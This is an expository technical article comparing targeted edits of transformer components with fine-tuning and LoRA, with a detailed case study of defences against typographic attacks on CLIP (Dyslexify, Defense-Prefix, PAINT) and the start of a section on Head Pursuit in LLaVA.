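# Editing selected components of a model compared with fine-tuning the whole

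## Activations, weights and the two ways to change a model

Editing selected components of a neural network means finding the parts that respond to a particular property of the input, or that produce a particular behaviour, and changing only those. The usual way to change a trained model is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples and may alter every number in the network. Component editing could take less computation, since there is less to change, and have narrower effects, since most of the model stays the same. Both possible advantages depend on how a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, builds its output.

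### How a transformer builds its output

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP block are called neurons. The attention heads and the MLP block add their outputs to the vector at each position, so that vector is a running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. This sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

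Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed why it makes sense to treat a single head as a separate part. Software normally joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result, written as a sum, O₁z₁ + O₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is the short vector that head i computes (often 64 or 128 numbers) and Oᵢ is that head's block. One can therefore remove or change a single term without altering the other heads in the layer. Their account leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part uses it, and this omission matters when someone removes a large term.

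The vector z is an activation, a value that a component computes from the input, so it differs from sentence to sentence. The matrix O consists of weights, which are set during training and are the same for every input.

Models that take images as input keep this design and put another network in front of it. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a vision encoder such as CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions) feeds a language model through a bridge module. The bridge may be a few MLP layers or a Q-former, a small transformer that condenses the image into a fixed number of vectors. It learns from large sets of image-text pairs to produce vectors that the language model can use alongside its word vectors. Many speech models have the same plan, with an audio encoder that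 turns short slices of sound into vectors. The component to edit may therefore be in the encoder, where an edit changes the language model's input, or in the language model, where an edit changes how that input is processed.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the trained weights Φ₀ and moves them, step by step along the gradient, to Φ₀ + ΔΦ. The difference ΔΦ has as many numbers as the model itself, so every new task produces another complete copy to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper form in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it:

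W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is very small. A square matrix of width 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at r = 8 together hold 65,536. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, one can add the product BA to W₀, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before.

On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With r = 4 and additions to only two kinds of attention matrix, it also cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning on the models that Hu and colleagues tried, so it is the natural comparison for any method promoted as making a small change. LoRA's changes are small but not necessarily localised. It usually adds matrices in every layer,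 and it can be trained without anyone knowing what a given head or neuron does.

### Editing activations

Activation editing leaves the weights alone and changes chosen activations while the model runs. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, put the common forms into one formula. For a head output z, the edited output is

z' = m ⊙ z + a

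where m and a are vectors of the same length as z, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The familiar edits are choices of m and a.

| Edit | m | a |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with its average | 0 | average of z over many inputs |
| Flip its sign | −1 | 0 |
| Weaken or strengthen it | a number such as 0.5 or 2 | 0 |
| Add an offset | 1 | a chosen vector |

Researchers can compute these vectors directly from a few hundred examples or learn them by training. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) computed them in *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method for making answers more truthful. They set m to 1 and pointed a from the head's average activation on false answers towards its average on true ones. The formula does not cover one useful edit, which is erasing a single direction d (of length one) from z and keeping the rest. This edit subtracts d(dᵀz), which mixes the entries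 of z and so requires a full matrix in place of m.

Activation edits sound like the opposite of weight edits, but often they are weight edits written down elsewhere. Multiplying entry by entry with m is the same as multiplying by diag(m), the matrix with m on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Since the head's next step is multiplication by O,

O(m ⊙ z + a) = (O diag(m))z + Oa

The right-hand side is an ordinary head with a new output matrix, O diag(m), plus a constant vector Oa that does not depend on the input. Permanently flipping a head, for example, means changing the sign of every number in its output block. Li and colleagues used this identity to write their offsets into the bias of each layer's output projection (a bias is a constant that a layer adds), and released the edited model as a normal set of weights. According to *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026),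 weights can absorb the removal of a direction but not a constant offset. This is true of weight matrices, but a bias can absorb the offset, and if the model was built without biases, someone has to add one.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a chosen layer, LoRA and adding an offset as changes to one expression, Wh + b, where h is the layer's input, W its weights and b its bias. Fine-tuning changes W and b freely, LoRA changes W by a low-rank amount, and an offset changes only b.

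An activation edit can't be folded into the weights unless it is applied the same way at every position and on every input. A model uses the same weights at every position, so an edit to the last token alone, or to the image positions and not the text, has no equivalent in the weights. Neither does an edit that applies only when a detector fires, or one that copies in an activation from a different input. These edits have to be made in code while the model runs.

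Conversely, most weight changes have no equivalent among these simple edits. For a head of 128 numbers in a model of width 4,096, m and a contain 256 adjustable numbers, while the output block has 524,288. Fine-tuning can also change which positions a head attends to, which scaling its output cannot do. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how far the two kinds of change agree inside an MLP block. For small changes, shifting the block's input reproduces every term that fine-tuning produces except the one from the block's last matrix, and shifting the block's output instead can account for that term too. A difference remains at the level of the whole layer, whose output is x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is what the MLP adds. Fine-tuning the MLP changes only F(x), whereas a linear edit to the sum changes both terms. In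 practice, their trained edits to the stream still came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04 per cent of the parameters. Those edits act on the entire stream, so the result does not directly support selecting individual heads to edit.

### A worked example

Suppose three heads add 2.0, 0.3 and −0.1 to the score of the word "pink", and nothing else affects it, so its score is 2.2. The only other possible word is "blue", whose score of 1.0 does not depend on these heads. The model then gives "pink" a probability of about 77 per cent.

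Removing the first head lowers the score by 2.0 to 0.2, and the probability of "pink" drops to 31 per cent. Flipping the head changes its contribution from +2.0 to −2.0, which lowers the score by 4.0 to −1.8 and the probability to 6 per cent. Flipping has twice the direct effect of removal because it subtracts the head's contribution twice.

In a real model, a head's direct contribution to "pink" is the dot product of Oz, the vector it adds to the stream, with the column of the final matrix for "pink". Its support for "pink" over "blue" is the dot product of Oz with the "pink" column minus the "blue" column. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) rank heads this way in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, but they warn that the number may differ from the effect of actually removing the head. Later layers take the altered stream as input, so their outputs may change too.

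Later components often compensate when an earlier one is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) knocked out attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, and late MLP blocks that normally worked against that answer did so less. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of a knockout was smaller than its direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), citing that work in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing the first head would lower "pink" by only 0.6, to 1.6. The model would still answer "pink", so someone who looked only at the answer would conclude that the head did not matter.

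Researchers disagree about where the compensation comes from. Part of it may come from the final normalisation, which divides the stream by its size. Removing a large term tends to shrink the stream, so the normalisation magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimated that this effect accounts for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where the head matters most. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attributed no more than 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to normalisation. But they disturbed only one or two neurons, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads, and disturbing a neuron probably changes the size of the stream much less.

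Ahmad and colleagues propose that some later components always oppose the signal in proportion to its strength. When the signal is removed, their opposition disappears too, and nothing new switches on. To test this, they asked four models whether statements were true or false and set the key neurons to a series of values. On their scale, +1 is the normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between the neuron's values for a true and a false version of the statement, and −1 is the value from the opposite version. If backup components switched on only after a failure, their contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, it followed a straight line between +1 and −1 for 68 of the 81 later components they examined, and 52 of those worked against the signal.

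For the toy model, a straight line means that flipping produces twice as much compensation as removal. Compensation restores 2.8 of the 4.0 lost, so "pink" ends at 1.0, level with "blue". The scale also shows that "removing" and "flipping" are imprecise terms. Unless the midpoint is zero, setting an activation to zero doesn't put it at the neutral point, and multiplying it by −1 doesn't give the opposite signal.

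### Responding to a property and causing a behaviour

A component can carry information about a property without the model ever using that information. The standard test for whether a component carries it is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the component's activations. Li, Patel and colleagues trained a probe for every head in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 pairs of questions and answers, to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the probes did no better than chance (50 per cent), and the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. A selectivity score is a cruder test that compares how strongly a neuron or head activates when the property is present and when it is absent. Either test can show that a component responds to the property, but only an intervention can show whether the model's output depends on that response.

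For example, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two heads in the first layer of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. The heads concentrate their attention to the same degree, but removing one had a large effect on the output, while removing the other had almost none.

Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero, but the activation may never normally be zero, in which case the damage may come from giving later layers an unusual input. Replacing the activation with its average is somewhat safer. Both versions remove all the information the component carries, relevant or not.

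Activation patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites that component's activation with the saved value, and checks whether the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts share the same language, grammar and kind of answer, so a shift points to a component that handles the landmark. Putting a corrupted activation into a good run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a good activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. The results can differ, for example when either of two heads can do the job alone, because restoring one head is then enough to recover the behaviour even though corrupting one has no effect.

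Even a clean causal result is established only for the prompts that produced it. Li, Khargonekar and Shen gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the balance between the letters shifted its preference between two unrelated answer words. Removing a single attention head took away 91 per cent of the effect when all the Bs came first, but removing twelve heads took away only 66 per cent when the Cs came first. Later experiments on editing single facts showed that a component that causes a behaviour need not be the best place to change it.

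### Four things to measure

Comparing a component edit with fine-tuning requires measuring the target effect, the side effects and the resources each method uses, and running a control that edits random components. The target effect is the change in the intended behaviour, measured on examples that were not used to find the components.

Researchers often don't analyse an edit's side effects, which are changes in anything it was not meant to touch. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on adjusting a model without training and found that few analysed side effects and few reported computing cost. In the study's own tests, methods that changed a model's internals were better at improving truthfulness and reducing bias, but often made the model less useful in general.

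Which method looks better in the truthfulness experiment depends on the measure. Li, Patel and colleagues used 5 per cent of the benchmark's questions for training. Editing heads raised the share of true answers from 31.6 to 49.1 per cent, while full fine-tuning raised it to 47.1 per cent. But the head edit changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary web text far more, by 0.40 as measured by KL divergence, against 0.01 for fine-tuning. This second comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, because its training alternated between the questions and the same kind of web text.

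Xu and colleagues varied the strength of fine-tuned changes, LoRA and offsets, and found similar curves for all of them. As strength increases, the target behaviour rises and then levels off, while general competence peaks near zero strength and declines on either side. If two methods are each tested at only one strength, the difference between their results may reflect different points on similar curves.

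The number of changed parameters understates the computation that component editing needs, because it leaves out the search for which components to edit. Lai and colleagues report changing 0.826 per cent of the parameters of Llama-3 8B with their best LoRA setting, and 0.002 per cent with LoFiT, a method that trains offsets for selected heads. To find at most twelve heads in Pythia-410M, Li, Khargonekar and Shen ranked all 384, kept 192, tested those by intervention to get down to 48, and then tried combinations, running the model again for each. *For What Reason?* (2026) uses attribution patching, which reduces the computation by estimating the effects of many patches from gradients, at some loss of precision.

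The random-component control applies the same edit to the same number of components chosen by chance. Without it, a drop in some behaviour may only mean that removing any heads would harm performance. Li, Khargonekar and Shen removed eight heads, selected using the letter strings, while the model judged which of two claims had more reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they removed random sets of eight from the same layers, so the choice of heads mattered. The truthfulness experiment used a different control, a random direction at the selected heads, which barely changed the score. This is evidence that the choice of direction mattered, but it is little evidence about the choice of heads.

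The choice of random set can decide the outcome. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B destroyed 97.1 per cent of the model's gain from seeing a sequence repeated. Removing a random set from the same layers destroyed 90.5 per cent, but 222 of its heads were also in the group. Removing a set of the same size from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9 per cent, but that set had a different mix of layers. A group of 443 is too large to allow a separate control from the same layers, though an edit to ten or twenty heads usually does allow one.

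## Heads that read text in images

CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, sometimes classifies an object by a word written on it. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues photographed a cat with a note reading "dog", and CLIP classified the photo as a dog (*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, 2022). Deliberately misleading the model this way is called a typographic attack. Typographic attacks are a convenient test for component editing because many applications of CLIP do not need it to read, and researchers can measure reading separately from object recognition.

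### Why a written word can override the object

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. To classify a photo, one writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption vector points most nearly the same way as the image vector. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write the probability of class i as

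p(i | x) = exp(cos(wᵢ, x) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, x) / τ)

where x is the image vector, wᵢ is the caption vector for class i, and τ is a constant that CLIP learned in training. Because τ is small, a slight turn of the image vector can change the answer. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the cosines are 0.27 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog". The model then gives "cat" a probability of 99 per cent. If a note on the cat moves the cosines to 0.25 and 0.27, "dog" gets 88 per cent.

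CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a brand name or a book title, so an encoder that can read will match more pairs correctly. The training doesn't rank the object above the word, so a written word can lead the model to misidentify the object. Gabriel Goh and colleagues first described this problem in 2021 and, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), summed it up as "reading first, looking later". The problem also affects larger systems. *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark of photos with real written words, found that vision-language models lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on average, with no noticeable link to model size.

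The image encoder in most of these experiments is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into a grid of square patches, turns each patch into a token, and adds a summary token (also called the class token), whose final vector becomes x. MLP blocks process each position separately, so information about a written word can reach the summary token only through the attention heads. Blocking the heads that carry this information should therefore keep it out of x, even if the patch tokens still contain it.

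### How Dyslexify chooses the heads

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) looked for these heads in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, at five sizes from ViT-B (the smallest) to ViT-bigG. They printed a wrong class name on each photo in ImageNet-100, a set of photos in 100 classes. At every layer, they trained two probes on the summary token, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word.

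The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99 per cent by the last layer in every model, whereas the object probe improved gradually. Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes and MLP blocks tended to lower it, so Hufe and colleagues searched only the attention heads.

They rank the heads with a typographic attention score:

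T = Σₓ [ Σₜ 1(t) Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) ]

Aₜ(x) is the head's attention from the summary token to patch t of image x, and 1(t) equals 1 if the patch contains text and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on text. Both sums exclude the summary token's attention to itself. The outer sum runs over 10,000 photos with little text of their own, to which Hufe and colleagues added words in the bottom two rows of patches. On a grid of 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would have an average share of 2/14, or about 0.14. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after those layers.

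Since the added text is always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of every image would also score highly. The next step should catch most such heads, because it tests what happens when each one is removed. Hufe and colleagues go down the ranking from the top and try each head in addition to those they have already removed:

- If removing the head does not raise accuracy on images with added text, they skip it. After ten skips in a row, they stop.
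- If removing it does help, they check accuracy on the clean images. They stop if the loss compared with the original model has reached 1 per cent, and otherwise add the head to the set.

The 1 per cent limit applies to all the removed heads together. Removing a head here means setting its contribution to the summary token to zero and leaving its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. The search uses no gradients, but it needs labelled images because it measures accuracy at each step.

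### What changed in the five models

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT contain 1,000, 180 and 110 images, respectively, of objects with misleading notes.

| Model | Heads removed | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with added text | ImageNet-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | +12.0 | +31.1 | +14.6 | +19.9 | +0.6 |
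| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | +16.6 | +10.0 | +14.6 | +20.3 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | +15.2 | +26.7 | +21.8 | +21.3 | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | +12.0 | +9.4 | +16.4 | +22.1 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | +11.9 | +20.0 | +21.8 | +16.7 | −0.3 |

By this count, the removed heads make up at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads. The totals imply twelve heads per layer, but the standard versions of the four larger models have sixteen, so the true shares are probably lower (7.6 per cent for ViT-L). The gains on real notes matter more than those on ImageNet-100, because Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using ImageNet-100 images with the same kind of text printed on them. The 1 per cent limit held only for ImageNet-100. On other clean images, ViT-L lost 1.7 points at telling aircraft apart and 1.2 points at recognising food.

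Two further experiments distinguish whether a head responds to text from whether it causes the error. In head 5 of layer 6, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, the summary token attends mostly to itself but shifts its attention to the patches when the image contains text. The size of that shift alone distinguished images with added text from the originals with an AUC of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the originals on which the head was active contained watermarks or copyright tags, which shows that the head responds to text in general and not only to text added for the experiment.

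To test causation, Hufe and colleagues set the summary token's attention to itself to a chosen value α in all the selected heads, and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α. The written word had less effect on the answer as they raised α from 0 to 1, and more as they lowered it, which turned the heads up. The increase in errors when the heads were turned up is better evidence than removal alone, since general damage to the model would not produce it. But the experiment had no control with randomly chosen heads, so it doesn't show how much more these heads matter than others.

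The method also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for classifying skin lesions. Hufe and colleagues repeated the search with lesion images and tested the result on four datasets.

| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | With added text, before | With added text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 32.5 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
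| HAM10k | 35.7 | 40.2 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

On the melanoma set, the edit recovered 19.3 of the 22 points of accuracy lost to the text. On HAM10k it recovered only 4.9 of 16.2, so the protection is far from complete. Accuracy on HAM10k images without the text rose by 4.5 points, which suggests that the removed heads were already doing some harm on ordinary lesion images.

### The comparison with Defense-Prefix

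Hufe and colleagues compared the accuracy of Dyslexify with that of one trained defence, Defense-Prefix, on ViT-L. Defense-Prefix leaves both encoders frozen and learns only a vector of a few hundred numbers for one new word, which goes before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Azuma and Matsui train it with two losses. One is the usual classification loss on images with a wrong word printed on them. The other, with three times the weight, penalises any difference between the class probabilities with and without the prefix on clean images. The comparison is therefore between a small edit to the image encoder and a small addition to the text encoder's input, and neither method fine-tunes the whole model.

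| Accuracy on ViT-L (%) | Original | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| Disentangling | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| PAINT | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Food-101, clean | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

On the three sets of real notes, Dyslexify gets 88 more images right than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100, 40 fewer on Disentangling, and 5 more on PAINT, which is too small a difference to mean much. Defense-Prefix has the higher simple average of the three percentages, 72.3 to 69.3, but Dyslexify gets more of the 1,290 pooled images right, 70.0 per cent to 65.9. On clean images, Defense-Prefix is ahead on two sets out of three, though one of them is ImageNet-100, whose images it was trained on.

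Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, later ran both defences on all five model sizes. On average, Dyslexify again did better on RTA-100 (66.1 per cent to 63.6) and PAINT (70.9 to 67.8), and Defense-Prefix did better on Disentangling (67.8 to 63.7). On the two largest models, however, Dyslexify was also ahead on Disentangling.

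On one H200 graphics card, searching for the heads to edit took about a quarter as long as training the prefix for ViT-B, but slightly longer for ViT-L (23,518 seconds against 23,145). Hufe and colleagues report that a much smaller sample of images leads to nearly the same heads, which would shorten the search. They could also run the search on a 24-gigabyte card for every model size.

### Defences that fine-tune the weights

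Ilharco and colleagues did fine-tune CLIP against typographic attacks. Their method, also called PAINT, trains the model on images with added text to get new weights θ₁, and then mixes these with the original weights θ₀:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Ilharco and colleagues choose α on held-out data to balance accuracy on the new task against ordinary accuracy. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on their 110 photos of real notes rose by 41 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Dyslexify gained only 14.6 points on the same photos with a model of the same size, but the two figures are not comparable. Ilharco and colleagues used the original CLIP and a choice between two labels. The ViT-L that Hufe and colleagues edited already got 61.8 per cent right in their test before any defence, so it could not have gained 41 points.

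Azuma and Matsui made a more controlled comparison on the smaller ViT-B/32. They fine-tuned the image encoder with PAINT on the same ImageNet-100 attack images they used for the prefix, and set α to 0.35.

| Average accuracy on ViT-B/32 (%) | Original CLIP | PAINT | Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sets with printed text | 34.6 | 49.9 | 44.2 |
| Three sets with real notes | 46.8 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
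| Ten clean sets | 61.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Fine-tuning did better on printed text and worse on real notes, possibly because it adapted to the fonts and layout of the training images. Tests with printed text can therefore rank two defences in the wrong order, though they may still be reliable for measuring a model's weakness. This qualifies the finding in *SCAM* that printed text is a reliable substitute in tests because it reduces accuracy by about as much as real text.

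Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, trained CLIP to prefer the object's label to the written one, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on clean images. Their best version averaged 51.7 per cent accuracy on eight datasets with printed text, against 46.3 for PAINT and 40.6 for Defense-Prefix. The comparison did not include real notes, on which Defense-Prefix had done better than PAINT.

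None of these comparisons tested Dyslexify against fine-tuned weights on the same model, so it is still unknown whether removing heads works better than fine-tuning in this case. Dyslexify beats the prefix on two sets of real notes, and the prefix beats fine-tuning on real notes, but these results can't be combined to rank Dyslexify above fine-tuning because the comparisons used models of different sizes with different training data.

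### Side effects and limits

The main side effect is worse reading, which does not show up in the small losses on clean images because classifying objects does not require reading. Hufe and colleagues measured reading on IIIT5K, a set of word images, by asking the models to match each image with the right word from a list. With the shorter lists, accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent in ViT-B and from 65.8 to 35.5 per cent in ViT-L. The larger models lost between 12 and 20 points. They therefore recommend the edited models only where misleading text is a greater risk than losing the ability to read. Some trade-off of this kind may be hard to avoid. When Afzali and colleagues varied the strength of a learned change to CLIP's output vectors, better reading came with worse object recognition and vice versa.

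Dyslexify protects only the summary token. Many vision-language models, including LLaVA, also pass the patch tokens to the language model, and these tokens still contain the text.

Hufe and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to get around the defence. They argue that this was not feasible because an attacker cannot compute gradients through the choice of a written word. This is a weak reason, since an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. They themselves warn that someone could design text to draw more attention from the selected heads.

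A simpler defence works better, at least on printed text. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find the words in each image and blurred them before the image entered the model. On ImageNet-100 with added text, this beat Dyslexify in all five models, by 1.7 points in ViT-B and 10.8 in ViT-G, and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every image, whereas removing heads adds no work after the search. Still, the result shows that the components that cause an error are not necessarily the best place to correct it. *QuISE* (2026) also edits the image, partly because users of closed models cannot access the attention heads. It replaces influential text with unrelated words and changes the model's answer only if two such replacements lead to the same new answer.

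### Finding the heads without labels

Liu and colleagues object that Dyslexify ranks heads by where they attend, without checking what they output. A head may attend to a patch with text and output something other than the word. Their method examines the head's output instead.

For each layer in the last fifth of the network, the method trains a sparse dictionary on ImageNet images without their labels. The dictionary rewrites the output of every head in that layer as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. The method then uses two scores to find heads whose patterns are mostly about text.

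The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of CLIP vectors for the images that activate a pattern most strongly. It is high for a pattern that responds to Siamese cats, because the images are similar, and low for one that responds to lettering, because the labels, posters and watermarks appear on unrelated objects. Liu and colleagues select the heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

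The text attribution score uses images to which they have added a strip of text in a known place. For a pattern with activation b, the effect of slightly increasing the attention score of token j is

aⱼ(gⱼ − b), where b = Σₖ aₖgₖ

Here aⱼ is the attention on the token and gⱼ is how well the content taken from it matches the pattern. A text patch counts only if it contributes more than the attention-weighted average, however much attention it receives. The final score, from 0 to 1, compares the average positive effect of text patches with that of other patches.

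An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), used the same derivative but replaced the trained dictionary with random directions in each head's output. If a random direction has probability p of isolating text cleanly, log(1 − P)/log(1 − p) draws give a probability P of finding at least one that does. For p = 0.01 and P = 0.95, that is about 300 draws per head. The approach depends on heads having short output vectors, because p would be much smaller in the full residual stream.

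After selecting the heads, Liu and colleagues make the summary token attend only to itself in those heads, which is the α = 1 setting from Dyslexify. They also tried a gated version, which does this only when a head's output on the current image is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. The table gives averages over the five model sizes. The last column shows results on a new set of images, to which an image-editing model added words as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and so on.

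| Average accuracy (%) | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
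| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The improvement over Dyslexify is large on Disentangling and modest elsewhere. On PAINT, the new method is slightly behind Dyslexify's originally published figures, which came from a search with more data. The improvement also depends on model size. On ViT-H the Clarity Score raised Disentangling accuracy by 46.9 points, to 86.2 per cent, but on ViT-L Dyslexify did better on every attack set except Disentangling. On ViT-bigG the Clarity Score lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, and gating reduced that loss to 0.4. Only the ungated Clarity Score uses no labels, since Liu and colleagues tuned the text-attribution threshold and the gate's trigger on attacked images with known answers.

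Liu and colleagues also ran a control with randomly chosen components, which Dyslexify lacked. For each model they drew twenty random sets of late heads, each the same size as the Clarity Score selection. The random sets changed accuracy on attacked images by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and lowered it on clean images by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The selected heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. The choice of heads therefore matters, but an occasional random set does nearly as well.

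The heads respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, text attribution ranked the heads almost the same way as with real words in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98) and similarly in ViT-H (0.79). In ViT-B, even a blank or solid strip at the edge of the image gave a ranking that predicted the effect of suppressing each head about as well as real words did, so some of that model's "text" heads may respond to borders in general.

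Finally, Liu and colleagues applied the method to the image encoders of seven vision-language models that pass on patch tokens, setting the selected heads to zero at every position. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. Depending on question difficulty, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL 8B and by 1.1 to 2.4 points for Gemma-3 12B, but it barely changed for the three InternVL3.5 models. In Gemma-3 12B, zeroing a random set of heads from the same layers worked just as well on the easy and medium questions, but gave accuracy 0.9 points lower on the hard ones.

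## Heads for colour, quantity and sentiment in vision-language models

Dyslexify turns off heads in an image encoder, which produces vectors rather than text. In a vision-language model such as LLaVA, the language model that follows the encoder also has attention heads, and their output to the residual stream affects the score of every word in the vocabulary. Researchers can therefore look for heads tied to a property such as colour by checking whether their output points towards colour words. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, turned this idea into a search method. By flipping 16 heads, they removed most of the words for colour, sentiment or quantity from LLaVA's captions, with a modest loss of caption quality.

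### How Head Pursuit scores a head

The method runs the model on n inputs and records what one head adds to the residual stream. It averages this output over the tokens of a text prompt or the patches of an image, so each input gives one vector with the same dimension as the stream. These vectors are the rows of a matrix H.

The method also needs a dictionary D. Its rows come from the unembedding matrix, the final matrix that turns the stream into word scores, and each row is the vector for one token. To look for colour heads, Basile and colleagues keep only the rows for a list of colour words.

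They then approximate H with a small number of rows from D. The algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, comes from signal processing and is greedy, meaning that it adds the best available word at each step. Let R be the part of H that is still unexplained, which at the start is all of it. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose the word p that best matches R over all inputs: p = argmaxⱼ Σᵢ |dⱼ · rᵢ|, where dⱼ is row j of D and rᵢ is row i of R.
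2. Add p to the set S of chosen words and refit every coefficient by least squares: W = argmin ‖H − W D_S‖, where D_S contains only the chosen rows.
3. Recalculate what is left: R = H − W D_S.

After the last round (the 50th in most of the experiments), the head's score is the share of the variance in H that the chosen words reproduce. The method ranks all heads by this score and takes the top k.

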